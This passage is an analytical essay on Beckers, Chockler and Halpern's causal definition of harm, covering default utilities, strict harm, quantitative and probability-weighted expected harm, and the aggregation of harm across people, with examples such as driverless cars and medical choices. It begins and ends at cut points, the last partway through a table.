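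- FH = F: if it steers for the fence, it hits the fence;
- CH = C ∧ ¬FH: it hits the stationary car if there is one and the fence has not stopped it first.

O is 0.5 if FH = 1, 0 if CH = 1 and FH = 0, and 1 if both are 0.

| | C | F | FH | CH | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F ← 0, with CH held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model works like Batman's, with the fence in place of the heart attack and the stationary car in place of the cannonball. If the default is 1, the utility of being unhurt, then H1 holds because Bob's utility of 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because of the contrast in the last row. The car did not in fact hit the stationary vehicle, and with that held fixed, Bob would have been unhurt if his car had not hit the fence. The car therefore harmed him. The harm is not strict, however, because H3 fails. Without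 the manoeuvre his utility would have been 0, and 0.5 is not less than or equal to 0.

In a 2021 paper, the philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg denied that there is any harm in a case much like this one. Beckers and colleagues disagree, but their definition allows the manufacturer to admit that its policy harmed Bob and still argue that the policy was justified. Under the definition, whenever an event causes harm that is not strict relative to some alternative, choosing that alternative would have caused strict harm. If the car had done nothing, for example, it would have caused Bob strict harm, because he would have ended up at 0, which is below the default, while steering for the fence would have given him 0.5.

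Bob rejects this defence. He says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. In the model, F then has a further value, 2, for alerting the driver. If Bob is right about his driving, F ← 2 leads to O = 1. All three conditions hold for that contrast without any contingency, so the car strictly harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues identify what this dispute is about without trying to settle it. Part of it is factual and depends on whether Bob could have reacted in time. The rest is about whether a manufacturer that left an option out of the software may also leave it out of the causal model. If it may, it can avoid a finding of strict harm by building cars that can do less. An investigator could prevent this by making the ten-second standard a variable and asking whether adopting it harmed Bob.

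Harm and strict harm can differ only if util(o″) < util(o) < util(o′), which requires at least three possible outcomes and a contingency that makes a difference. Beckers and colleagues call this quite rare. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern 2022), the companion paper on amounts of harm, restates H3 and then omits it for simplicity, because it rarely plays a role.

Many medical cases follow this pattern, though. A surgeon amputates an infected leg to save a patient's life, and the infection does not spread. If we hold that fact fixed but suppose the surgeon had not amputated, the patient is alive with both legs. Without H3, and with good health as the default, the amputation would therefore count as harm, just like the mistaken amputation of a healthy leg. Anyone who drops H3 must distinguish the two cases another way, for example by lowering the default for patients whose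 lives are in danger.

### A choice between two children

H3 uses "less than or equal to" rather than "less than". Beckers and colleagues illustrate what this allows with a choice like the one in *Sophie's Choice*, where an agent must choose which of two children will live and which will die. X = 1 saves child 1, and X = 2 saves child 2. L₁ and L₂ record whether each child lives. The agent's utility is highest, and equal to the default, if both children live, and lowest if neither does. If only one lives, the utility is in between, and it is the same whichever child survives.

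The agent chooses X = 1, so child 1 lives and child 2 dies. If the agent had chosen X = 2, the other child would have survived and the agent's utility would have been the same, so the comparative account implies no harm. But AC2 allows L₁ to stay at its actual value of 1 while X changes to 2. Both children then live, which is the better contrast that H2 requires. H1 holds because losing a child is below the default, and H3 holds because the two utilities it compares are equal. The choice therefore strictly harms the agent, and so would the other choice.

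If the inequality in H3 were "less than", the harm would not be strict, and neither would the harm of Batman's heart attack, since he would have died anyway. The weak inequality includes cases where the alternative is equally bad and excludes only those where it is worse.

For any single alternative that meets H1, strict harm and counterfactual harm differ only in such ties. Both accounts imply harm if the alternative would have been better for the person, and neither does if it would have been worse. A very small change in utility can therefore change the verdict. If the agent loved child 1 slightly more, saving child 1 would be a harm but not a strict one, while saving child 2 would still be a strict harm.

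The example also seems to conflict with Beckers and colleagues' rule against intervening on the separate variables that make up an outcome, since whether child 1 lives looks like such a variable. They could reply that L₁ and L₂ are causes of the outcome rather than parts of it, but they give no test for telling causes from parts.

### Which alternatives count

H2 requires only that some alternative in the model gives a better contrast. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg describe a case where this matters. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he had not sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. If we consider only the closest alternative, we compare one eye with two and conclude that the Joker did no harm.

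Beckers and colleagues use a variable TG, with the values 0, 1 and 2, for the number of Batman's eyes that are sprayed. The Joker sprayed one eye (TG = 1), but he could have sprayed neither (TG = 0), which would have been better for Batman. If the default is the utility of being unharmed, the Joker harmed Batman. The harm is also strict, because the definition requires only one suitable contrast, here TG = 0, even though TG = 2 would have been worse.

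The 2024 journal version adds a variant from the same philosophers. The Joker sprays gas in one of Batman's eyes, having only enough for one. The Riddler has his own can and is tempted to spray the other eye, but decides against it. If Batman had not had gas in exactly one eye, he would have had it in both, because the Riddler would have joined in. If the Joker had not sprayed, the Riddler would have left Batman alone. An account that removes the state "gas in exactly one eye" therefore compares it with a worse one and misses the harm. The BCH definition instead removes the Joker's spraying, which leaves no gas in either eye, so his action harmed Batman. Beckers and colleagues hold the Riddler's inaction fixed to show this, although in the story he would not have sprayed anyway.

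Because the definition considers every alternative in the model, it matters which ones the modeller includes. In an example by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river. Veronica grabs her arm and pulls her out, accidentally breaking the arm. Shiffrin counts this as harm because Veronica could have rescued Betty without breaking her arm.

Let P be 0 if Veronica does nothing and 1 if she rescues Betty and breaks her arm. If these are the only options, the alternative to the rescue is that Betty drowns. That is worse than what happened, so H2 fails and the rescue is not a harm, whatever the default is. Now let P also take the value 2, for a rescue that leaves the arm intact. H2 then holds because a better outcome was possible, and the verdict depends on the default. Veronica harmed Betty if d is the utility of being rescued uninjured, but not if d is the utility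 of drowning. Beckers and colleagues find the low default quite defensible, since all that would matter to someone in Betty's position is getting out alive. That reasoning would support a default of surviving with a broken arm at least as well, and the rescue would still not count as a harm.

The rescue and the fence each caused a small injury and prevented a large one. Yet in the two-option versions of the cases, Veronica's rescue is not a harm, while hitting the fence is a harm, though not a strict one. The verdicts differ because the crash model contains CH, a variable for the event that the manoeuvre prevented. If the river model had a variable for Betty's staying in the water, one could hold it at 0 and switch P to 0. She would then be out of the river without anyone having pulled her arm, and with a high enough default the rescue would harm her, though not strictly. Beckers and colleagues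 do not discuss this version. The added variable makes the two cases consistent, but it also shows that adding one reasonable variable can change the verdict.

### Why a default is not enough

Beckers and colleagues give two reasons for requiring a better contrast, rather than saying that an event harms someone whenever it causes an outcome below the default. One is that the default may be impossible to reach. For some diseases, surgery brings only temporary relief, and the patient dies if it fails. The default for such a patient is still to be alive and healthy, as it is for anyone else. Successful surgery leaves her below that default, but with the best outcome available, so it would be odd to call the surgery a harm.

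Their other reason applies even when the default is attainable. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg describe Barney, who has a painful disease and can take Pill A on Monday and Pill B on Tuesday. He believes that Pill A alone will cure him completely, so he takes only that pill. It cures him partly, but both pills would have cured him completely. Without Pill A, he would not have had even a partial cure.

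O is 2 for a complete cure, 1 for a partial cure and 0 for no cure, and utility increases with O. A and B record which pills Barney takes, and B = ¬A because he would consider Pill B only if he had missed Pill A.

| | A | B | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A ← 0, with B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B ← 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the default is a complete cure. Taking Pill A caused a partial cure, because Barney would have had no cure without it. A partial cure is below the default, so the simplified definition would imply that Pill A harmed him. H2 fails under the full definition, because switching A to 0 makes Barney worse off whether or not B is held fixed. Pill A therefore did not harm him, and Carlson, Johansson and Risberg agree.

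Beckers and colleagues regard the case as a problem for contrastive accounts of harm like Bontly's, because those accounts compare Barney's partial cure with the complete cure he would have had in the closest world where he does not take just one pill. They avoid this problem by not using closeness. They compare the partial cure only with outcomes that can result from changing A.

They do not mention the verdict in the last row of the table. Leaving Pill B untaken, rather than taking it, caused a partial rather than a complete cure. The omission meets H1, H2 and H3, so it strictly harmed Barney. This seems right, since taking the pill would have cured him completely.

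### Where the default comes from

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing a default because, they say, many factors can go into a good one. In their examples, Robin gets a low default because he is not entitled to golf clubs, but a high one when Batman has an established habit of buying them. The American waiter's default depends on custom and on his need for the income. Betty's depends on what would matter to her in the river.

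*Quantifying Harm* adds the example of a patient whose medication keeps her stable without curing her, which gives her a utility of 0.5. Beckers and colleagues think a default utility of 1 is reasonable if she regards any departure from normal health as unacceptable. If she has taken the medication for some time and become used to it, they suggest a default of 0.5. When effective treatments exist, they take being cured as the default.

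These reasons can conflict. If an employer has underpaid a worker for years, the next short pay packet does her no harm if the default is what she usually gets, but it does harm her if the default is what she is owed. Beckers and colleagues do not rank the reasons.

Beckers and colleagues regard disagreement about the default as a feature of the definition. People disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain harms the patient, and the definition can represent this as a disagreement about d. In another of their examples, a hospital uses an AI system to read brain scans. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family says that the hospital harmed the patient. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so her death should be compared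 only with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Beckers and colleagues represent this too as a dispute about the default.

In both examples, however, the disagreement may be about something other than the default. Someone who thinks that euthanasia does not harm the patient may think that death is better for her than continued pain. That is a claim about utilities, and in a model where those are the only two outcomes, it makes H2 fail whatever the default is. (If the model has a separate variable for pain, one can hold pain at zero and use a pain-free life as the contrast. The default then matters, but the harm is not strict.) The hospital's argument, like Bob's dispute with the manufacturer, is about which alternatives one may consider. A low default would give the hospital the verdict it wants but would not represent its argument.

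### Can the default produce any verdict?

If one can change the default from case to case without following a rule, one could decide on the verdict first and then pick a default to match. The definition would then agree with intuition in every example without explaining anything. In the journal version, Beckers and colleagues make a similar complaint about the RBT measure, writing that a default has little purpose if any action can be one.

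Beckers, Chockler and Halpern reply that, under their own definition, anyone who claims that an event was harmful must justify both the utility function and the default. They think a definition should show what reasonable people disagree about when they disagree about harm, and they do not expect each case to have a unique correct model. They also concede that applying the definition in practice requires guidelines on what counts as a reasonable default, that nobody had discussed the matter as far as they knew, and that it was beyond the scope of their paper. The wording of this concession is the same in the 2022 preprint and the 2024 journal version.

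The default is less flexible than the objection suggests, because d appears only in H1. Once the model and the utilities are fixed, no default can turn an event that fails H2 into a harm. Pill A did not harm Barney and the cannonball did not harm Batman, however high d is. An event that meets H2 is a harm exactly when d is above util(o). A default of 0 rules out all harm, since no utility is lower than 0. With a default of 1, H1 adds nothing to H2, and the definition becomes a formal version of Bontly's. The default is also set for the context, not for each event, so if two events in the same context leave the same person with the same outcome, either both meet H1 or neither does.

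This answers the objection that the default can produce any verdict. It does not help when H2 holds and the parties disagree about the default d, as they do over golf clubs and tips. The modeller also chooses the variables and their values, which determine whether H2 holds. In Veronica's case, changing either the options or the default can reverse the verdict, and Beckers and colleagues accept that both choices are open to debate.

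The expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* replaces the single default d with an interval from d_h to d_b. Outcomes below d_h can be harms, those above d_b can be benefits, and those in between are neither. The definition of harm uses d_h in place of d. In the paper's example, custom calls for a child's birthday present that costs between $15 and $20. A guest who brings something cheaper, or nothing, harms the child, and one who spends more benefits her. The interval allows for the vagueness of such customs, but the modeller still has to choose both ends.

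In an appendix to *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues describe the default utility as a cut-off that plays a similar role to their default action. They argue that the BCH definition gives false positives, because an action can be an actual cause of an outcome with utility below the default even when no one would call the action a harm.

Beckers and colleagues describe a simple case of this kind in the journal version. Two soldiers await an officer's decision on whether to shoot a suspected enemy. One is a spy who will do the opposite of what the officer orders. If the officer orders them to shoot, the loyal soldier kills the victim, and if not, the spy does. Suppose the officer gives no order. The loyal soldier does not shoot, and AC2 allows that fact to stay fixed. With it fixed, neither soldier would shoot if the officer gave the order, and the victim would live. Withholding the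 order is therefore an actual cause of the death. With being alive as the default, it is also a strict harm, since the victim would have died even if the officer had given the order.

Beckers and colleagues admit that it sounds much less plausible to blame the death on an officer who gave no order than on one who did. Changing the default helps with golf clubs and tips, but not here. The victim dies in both versions, and his claim to be alive does not depend on what the officer does, so any default that makes the order a harm also makes the lack of an order a harm. They suggest appealing to the normative difference between giving an order and not giving one, but leave the problem aside because it affects theories of causation in general.

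The journal version adds that a judgement of harm is morally neutral, because forest fires can harm people just as human actions can. Robin's default can still be based on what he is entitled to expect if the entitlement concerns only how well off he should be, and not whether anyone did wrong in leaving him worse off. But moral disagreements can still affect the verdict through the default utility d, even if the verdict does not imply that anyone is to blame.

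A rule based on the person's past would leave less room for such disagreements. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024), an article in *Law and Philosophy*, defends a causal account of harm with a historical baseline. The BCH definition could simply adopt that idea by setting d to the person's well-being just before the event. Keeping the golf clubs would then not harm Robin, and the heart attack would still harm Batman. Veronica's rescue would not harm Betty, who was drowning when it began. But the caddy who receives no clubs this season and the American waiter whose customer leaves no tip would not count as harmed, since neither is worse off than before.

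## How much harm, and how likely

Under the yes-or-no definition, a customer who tips 19% where 20% is customary harms the waiter, and so does one who tips nothing. Anyone choosing between harmful options needs to know which does more harm, and usually has to choose before knowing the outcomes. Under the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on both the severity and the probability of the possible harm. Beckers and colleagues cite this part of the proposal as a reason to extend their definition to amounts and probabilities of harm, which they do in *Quantifying Harm*.

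The paper has three versions. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern posted the first in September 2022, shortly before the paper whose definition it extends. The second appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2023. The third, an expanded version marked as under review, records Halpern's death on 13 February 2026. He was 72 and had been a professor at Cornell since 1996, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026).

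The formula for the amount of harm is the same in all three versions. The 2022 preprint defines causation for arbitrary statements, while the 2023 version defines it only for outcomes, which is enough for the formula. The wording of AC3 also changes, but this doesn't affect the paper's examples. The later versions use d_h, the lower end of the default interval, where the preprint uses d. The two are equal when there is a single default, so this section uses d.

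### The amount of harm

Suppose X = x happened and the outcome was o. Take any contrast, x′ and o′, for which X's being x rather than x′ is an actual cause of the outcome's being o rather than o′. The harm relative to that contrast is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where u is the utility function, which may now take any real value instead of only values from 0 to 1. The quantitative harm of X = x is the largest figure that any such contrast gives, or zero if there is no such contrast. It is positive exactly when H1 and H2 hold.

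Beckers and colleagues describe the amount of harm as roughly the gap between the default utility and the actual utility. The formula measures that gap if some contrast reaches the default, and otherwise measures the gap between the actual utility and the utility of the best contrast.

A restaurant tip shows the difference. Alice's bill is $100, and the waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100. The customary tip is 20%, so the default utility is 0.2. Alice has only $5 with her, tips must be in cash, and there is no cash machine nearby. If she leaves $1, the best contrast is a tip of $5, so the harm is min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04. If she leaves all $5, the waiter's utility is well below the default, but the harm is zero because she could not have left more.

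Now suppose Alice has $30. A $1 tip does harm of 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19, because she can now afford a tip that gives the waiter the default utility of 0.2. Any tip of $20 or more does no harm, so she can avoid harming him without giving him the full $30 that would maximise his utility.

Leaving the $5 tip caused zero harm, but bringing too little cash can still count as harming the waiter. Suppose the model also has a variable for how much cash Alice brought, and she would have left $20 if she had brought $30. Then bringing only $5 harmed the waiter by 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15.

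Adding these amounts across causes can give the wrong total, because they are not shares of a loss. Suppose a homeowner's utility is 1 if the forest stands and 0 if it burns, with a default of 1. In the wet forest, where a fire needs both lightning and a match, each is a but-for cause and does harm of 1, although the homeowner lost only 1. In the dry forest, where either is enough, neither is a cause by itself, so each does harm of 0 and only the pair does harm of 1.

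The paper leaves out H3, the condition for strict harm, which matters more for amounts of harm than for yes-or-no verdicts. In the self-driving car example, steering into the fence left Bob with a utility of 0.5, whereas a collision would have left him with 0. With a default of 1, steering did harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the formula can hold fixed the fact that he did not hit the stationary car. If the car had done nothing, the best contrast would have been the fence, so the harm would also have been 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A car programmed to minimise quantitative harm would therefore have no basis for selecting one action over the other. If the injury from the fence were a little worse, with a utility of 0.4, steering would do harm of 0.6 and doing nothing would do harm of 0.4, so the car's programming would select the collision.

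Beckers and colleagues mention a strict version of the measure, which is zero whenever H3 fails. Under it, steering does no strict harm but doing nothing does some, so the car steers. Using the measure to choose between actions in cases like this one therefore requires H3.

### Medication or surgery

The formula gives the harm in a single context. If the context is uncertain, the expected harm is the sum of the harm in each context multiplied by that context's probability. Beckers and colleagues note that the equations may be uncertain too, but they set this aside.

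Their first example is the patient whose medication keeps her stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery would either cure her completely, for a utility of 1, or, with probability p, kill her, for a utility of 0. The expected utility is 0.5 with medication and 1 − p with surgery, so surgery is better if p is below 0.5.

With a default of 1, Beckers and colleagues give the harm of medication as 0.5 and the expected harm of surgery as p. These figures appear in all three versions of the paper, but do not follow from the definition. Surgery would cure the patient in one of the two contexts to consider and kill her in the other.

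- If surgery would cure her, medication does harm of min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5, and surgery does none.
- If surgery would kill her, medication does no harm, because the only alternative to it is worse. Surgery does harm of min(1, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5, because the best she could have had instead was 0.5.

The expected harm is therefore 0.5(1 − p) for medication and 0.5p for surgery. The printed figures come from subtracting the actual utility from the default without checking whether the default was attainable. The mistake does not affect the ranking, because medication's expected harm exceeds surgery's by 0.5 − p on either calculation, so surgery has the lower expected harm whenever p is below 0.5.

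If the patient has become used to her medication, the lower default of 0.5 applies. The medication then does no harm in either context, but the expected harm of surgery is still 0.5p. Defaults between the higher and lower values give intermediate results.

| Default | Expected harm of medication | Expected harm of surgery | Surgery does less harm if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5(1 − p) | 0.5p | p < 1/2 |
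| 0.75 | 0.25(1 − p) | 0.5p | p < 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 0.1(1 − p) | 0.5p | p < 1/6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5p | never |

In the yes-or-no definition, the default determines only which outcomes are bad enough to count. Here it also determines the largest acceptable risk of death, which is 1 − 0.5/d for a default d between 0.5 and 1. People who disagree about whether the patient's default is 0.6 or 0.75 therefore disagree about whether that limit is one in six or one in three.

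Beckers and colleagues think the last row captures the sensible idea that one should not risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain. But it also implies that minimising harm rules out the surgery however small p is, so a patient would have to give up a complete cure to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of dying. Beckers and colleagues define benefit separately from harm but propose no rule for weighing the two. The RBT decision rule weighs them and, with medication as the default action, recommends surgery when p is below 1/(2 + λ). An agent with a harm aversion of 10 would therefore accept a risk below one in twelve.

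### What minimising expected harm amounts to

The surgery figures follow a general pattern. Assume that every contrast that matters comes from simply switching the action, with nothing else held fixed. Let M be the utility of the best outcome that any available action would bring in a given context. The formula then simplifies to

harm of a = min(d, M) − min(d, u(a)),

where u(a) is the utility of what action a brings in that context. If u(a) is at or above d, both terms equal d and the harm is zero. If it is below d, the formula gives the gap between u(a) and either the default or the best attainable outcome, whichever is lower.

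The first term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which action has the least expected harm. Minimising expected harm is therefore the same as maximising the expected value of min(d, u), which is utility with any value above the default counted as equal to the default. With the default at 0.5, being cured counts for no more than being stable, so the chance of a cure cannot offset the risk of death.

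If the default is at least as high as every attainable utility, the cap has no effect. The harm of an action is then what decision theorists call regret, the amount by which the action's utility falls short of the best possible in the circumstances. Minimising expected regret gives the same choice as maximising expected utility.

When holding a variable fixed makes a difference, as in the fence case, expected harm can rank actions in a way that no cap on utility would.

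Expected harm also requires probabilities. Beckers and colleagues point out that rules for choosing without probabilities, such as making the worst case as good as possible, apply to harm as well. This rule would not help the patient choose between medication and surgery if her default is 1, since both do harm of 0.5 in their worst contexts. If her default is 0.5, the rule leads to medication.

### Driving at the speed limit

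In the paper's next example, a manufacturer must decide whether its driverless cars should travel at the speed limit or at 80% of it. The probability of a fatal accident on a trip is one in a million at the limit and one in two million at the lower speed. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower safe one 0.9, and a fatal one −1,000,000. Most people drive at the limit and would prefer a car that does the same, even after hearing the accident figures. Beckers and colleagues attribute these facts to research but give no citation for them, so the numbers are best treated as assumptions.

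They divide the possibilities into three contexts. With a default of 1, the harms are as follows.

| Context | Probability | Harm at the limit | Harm at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident at either speed | 999,999 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fatal accident only at the limit | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1,000,000.9 | 0 |
| Fatal accident at either speed | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains only zeros because neither speed makes a difference to a driver who would die at both. The expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and about 0.1 at the lower speed. Lowering the default to 0.9 removes the harm of arriving late but leaves the expected harm at the speed limit at about 0.5. Minimising expected harm therefore favours the lower speed with either default, as does maximising expected utility, although most people prefer the speed limit.

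Beckers and colleagues conclude that people do not use the probabilities as they stand, but this doesn't follow from the example alone, because it depends on the utility assigned to death. The slower speed is worthwhile only if an extra one-in-two-million chance of dying outweighs a loss of 0.1 in utility, which means the loss of utility from death must be at least 200,000 times the utility of a quick trip. A driver who considered the loss from death smaller than that could prefer the speed limit without misjudging any risk.

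Such a driver would not need to be reckless either. A trip that takes half an hour at the speed limit takes seven and a half minutes longer at 80% of that speed. The slower policy saves one life in every two million trips and adds more than 28 years of driving time across those trips.

### Weighting small probabilities

To match what people prefer, Beckers and colleagues turn to probability weighting, an idea from decision theory. A weighting function w takes a probability and returns a number from 0 to 1, which may be larger or smaller than the probability itself. The weighted expected harm of X in model M is

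Σ w(Pr(u)) · QH(M, u, X),

where the sum runs over all contexts u, and QH is the quantitative harm in each. If w(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected harm. The first two versions of the paper call it "weighted quantitative harm", and the expanded version adds "expected" to the name.

In the driving example, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern suppose that people treat a probability of one in two million as 0 and a probability of 999,999 in a million as 1. The weighted harm of driving at the speed limit is then 1 × 0 + 0 × 1,000,000.9 = 0, and the weighted harm of driving more slowly is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. This reverses the ranking, so driving at the limit now does less harm.

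A function that ignores small probabilities would not fit every case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they gave too much weight to the risk of another attack. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that this significantly increased deaths. Beckers and colleagues report a common explanation, which is that people tend to underweight rare events when they judge from experience, since most drivers have never had a fatal accident, and to overweight them when they judge from a description. A recent bad experience, such as a death in the family, can lead people who judge from experience to overweight rare events too.

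### Dividing the contexts more finely

The definition applies w to the probability of each context separately, so the weighted harm depends on how finely the modeller divides the contexts, even when the division has nothing to do with harm.

Suppose the modeller adds 21 coin tosses to the driving model as outside variables. The tosses affect neither the car nor the driver. But each of the three contexts now splits into more than two million, one for every sequence of heads and tails, and each of these has a probability below one in two million. If w maps all probabilities that small to zero, every term in the sum is zero. The slower speed then no longer does any weighted harm, and the manufacturer has no reason to prefer one speed to the other.

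Overweighting small probabilities produces the opposite error. Let w(p) be the square root of p, and consider a 1% chance of one unit of harm. In a single context, the weighted harm is 0.1. Adding one irrelevant coin toss splits that context into two of 0.5% each, and the weighted harm rises to 0.14. After seven tosses it is 1.13, which is more than the 1 it would be in the undivided model if the harm were certain.

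This can be avoided for every possible division only if the weight of two contexts together equals the sum of their separate weights. w(p) must then be proportional to p, which amounts to no weighting at all. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's original prospect theory, which describes how people choose under risk, faces a similar objection because it weights the probability of each outcome separately.

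The economist John Quiggin's theory of rank-dependent utility offers a way out, and Beckers and colleagues cite his book on it but do not adopt his method. Applied to harm, one would list the possible amounts from smallest to largest, h₁ to hₙ, with h₀ = 0, and calculate

Σ (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁) · w(probability that the harm is at least hᵢ).

Coin tosses cannot change this figure because they do not change how likely each amount of harm is. In the driving example, the figure is still 0 for the speed limit and 0.1 for the slower speed, so Beckers and colleagues can get everything they want from the example without weighting contexts one at a time.

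The introduction to Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's paper describes a special case of the better formula. In a 2021 study, Heidari, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy assume that a policy harms each person by either one unit or nothing, and they apply w to each person's total probability of being harmed. If a person suffers one unit of harm in each of two contexts, and each context has probability p/2, their method gives w(p), while the definition of Beckers and colleagues gives 2w(p/2).

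### Description or advice

A weighting function can describe how people judge risks or prescribe how a policymaker should judge them. Beckers and colleagues want the formal measure to stay reasonably close to people's judgements, because otherwise people will not be comfortable with policies based on it. But they also say a policymaker must weigh how people judge risks against how they ought to judge them, and they do not explain how to do this.

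They do suggest one reason to take some of the weights seriously. People may be familiar with certain risks because the activities that carry them are part of a normal life, and they may be willing to accept more danger for the sake of such a life. They might accept some risk for the freedom to drive to the pharmacy, but not to live near a factory that produces poisonous gas.

That may well be true, but a weighting function is a poor way to represent it. Since w takes only a probability as input, it must give a one-in-a-million risk from driving the same weight as a one-in-a-million risk from a gas leak. To weight them differently, the modeller has to use a different w for each, and Beckers and colleagues give no rule for choosing it beyond the observations about experience and description. If people value the freedom to drive, that value belongs in the utility function, where the modeller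 can compare it with the value of other things.

As advice, treating very small probabilities as zero also has a practical problem, because small risks add up. Someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000 trips. On the example's figures, her chance of dying in an accident over that time is about 4% if she drives at the speed limit and 2% at the lower speed. Ignoring the extra risk on each trip amounts to ignoring an extra 2% chance of death, which few people would treat as zero. The manufacturer's decision covers all its customers' trips, and it should expect about 500 more deaths per billion trips at the speed limit than at the lower speed.

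Gigerenzer's finding supports the same conclusion. The weights people gave to the risks of flying and driving after the attacks may describe their choices accurately, but acting on those weights led to deaths. The evidence Beckers and colleagues cite therefore supports weighting much better as a description of people's judgements than as advice.

### Do people have a moving default?

Until 2023, the argument for a default utility was that it gave intuitive answers in examples. The conference version adds experimental evidence. According to Beckers and colleagues, people choose differently between the same options depending on whether the setting is high-value or low-value, as one would expect if the setting raised or lowered their default.

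They cite an experiment by Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), reported in *The influence of contextual reward statistics on risk preference*. In it, 21 participants lay in a brain scanner and chose repeatedly between a sure sum of money and an even chance of double that sum or nothing. In some blocks of 140 choices the sure sums ranged from £1 to £5, and in others from £2 to £6. The participants saw the range before each block. Many sums occurred in both kinds of block, so the researchers could compare how the same person treated the same choice in two settings. At the end, each participant received £17 plus the result of one randomly selected choice.

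On average, the setting made no difference to how often people gambled, even for sums that occurred in both low-value and high-value blocks. Rigoli and colleagues found a difference only when they accounted for individual tastes. Twelve participants gambled more as the sums got larger, and they tended to gamble more on a given sum in a low-value block. Nine gambled more as the sums got smaller, and they tended to gamble more on a given sum in a high-value block. Both groups behaved as though £4 were a larger amount among small sums than among large ones. The correlation between a person's taste for large gambles and the effect of the setting was 0.56. The effect was present in the first 20 choices of a block and did not grow.

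In *Neural processes mediating contextual influences on human choice behaviour*, Rigoli, Friston and Dolan (2016) repeated the experiment with 30 people and much shorter blocks of five choices, and found a similar correlation of 0.50. *A Bayesian model of context-sensitive value attribution* describes the same pattern with decks of cards, and *Risk preference and choice stochasticity during decisions for other people* lists six earlier papers that report it. The effect seems real, although the samples are small and much of the work comes from one group.

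It is less clear whether the effect is evidence for a default utility. Rigoli and colleagues attribute it to a change in the subjective value of money. Beckers and colleagues reply that a change in the default would explain it just as easily, and that new experiments would have to distinguish the two explanations.

A calculation suggests that the default explanation needs further assumptions. Suppose utility is measured in pounds and the default is the average sure sum, £3 in a low-value block and £4 in a high-value one. Someone can take £3 or gamble on £6.

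- In the low-value block, taking the £3 does no harm, since it meets the default. In the high-value block it does harm of £1 if the gamble would have won, for an expected harm of £0.50.
- Gambling does harm of £3 if it loses, because the person could have had the £3 instead. The expected harm is £1.50 in both blocks.

As the default rises, the sure sum becomes more harmful but the gamble does not. Anyone who minimises expected harm should therefore be more inclined to gamble on this choice in the high-value block. The nine participants who preferred small gambles tended to do so, but the other twelve tended to do the opposite. A moving default can explain the choices of those twelve only with a further assumption, such as that they were attracted to falling short of the default. Rigoli and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for prospect theory. If people measured outcomes from the sure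 sum and disliked losses, all of them should have gambled less as the sums grew.

The model that fitted the choices best is equally compatible with both explanations. In high-value blocks, it subtracts a fixed amount, τ, from every sum before comparing the options. This could mean that the setting lowers the value of every sum by τ, or that it makes people measure every sum from a level that is τ higher, since the equation is the same. A model that divided the sums instead, changing the scale rather than the starting point, fitted clearly worse in the first experiment. In the second, the two models fitted almost equally well, with scores of 19,070 for subtraction and 19,079 for division (lower is better).

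The brain scans in the second experiment tended to support the other explanation. In the midbrain region whose response tracked how strongly the setting affected people's choices, the responses to £5 and £3 differed more in low-value blocks, which suggests a change of scale. But in the ventral striatum, responses were higher overall in low-value blocks, which suggests a change of starting point.

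The design also makes the two explanations hard to separate, because every gamble could pay £0, which is below any plausible default. A better test would include some choices whose outcomes were all well above the default in both settings, such as £10 for certain against an even chance of £8 or £12. None of these outcomes would count as harm, so moving the default from £3 to £4 could not affect the choice, but a change in the utility function could. Even then, the experiment would show only how people choose for themselves, and another would be needed to find out whether they judge harm to others by the same default.

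## Adding up harm to many people

Most decisions that regulators care about affect many people. Beckers and colleagues reject, as a general rule, measuring the harm of such decisions by adding up the expected harm to each person. Adding harms this way requires a unit of harm to count the same for everyone, and even if one accepts that, the total doesn't reflect who suffers. Suppose two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One policy harms only poor African Americans, and the other harms people chosen at random. The totals are equal, but most people would feel quite differently about the two policies.

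### One victim or a lottery

A plain sum also ignores how a policy spreads risk. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, imagine 100 people, one of whom must suffer one unit of harm. A policymaker could choose Bob, toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, or draw lots among all 100. The total expected harm is 1 in every case. More generally, the sum is the same whether n people each face a 1/n chance of a harm or one person is certain to suffer it.

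People still prefer some of these policies to others. Beckers and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that we find it particularly troubling to put all the risk on one victim. Heidari and colleagues explain such preferences by weighting people's individual probabilities of harm before adding them up. They use curves that overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, including a family that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed. One curve in that family, w(p) = exp(−√(−ln p)), gives the following totals.

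| Who bears the risk | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Bob alone | 1 | 1 |
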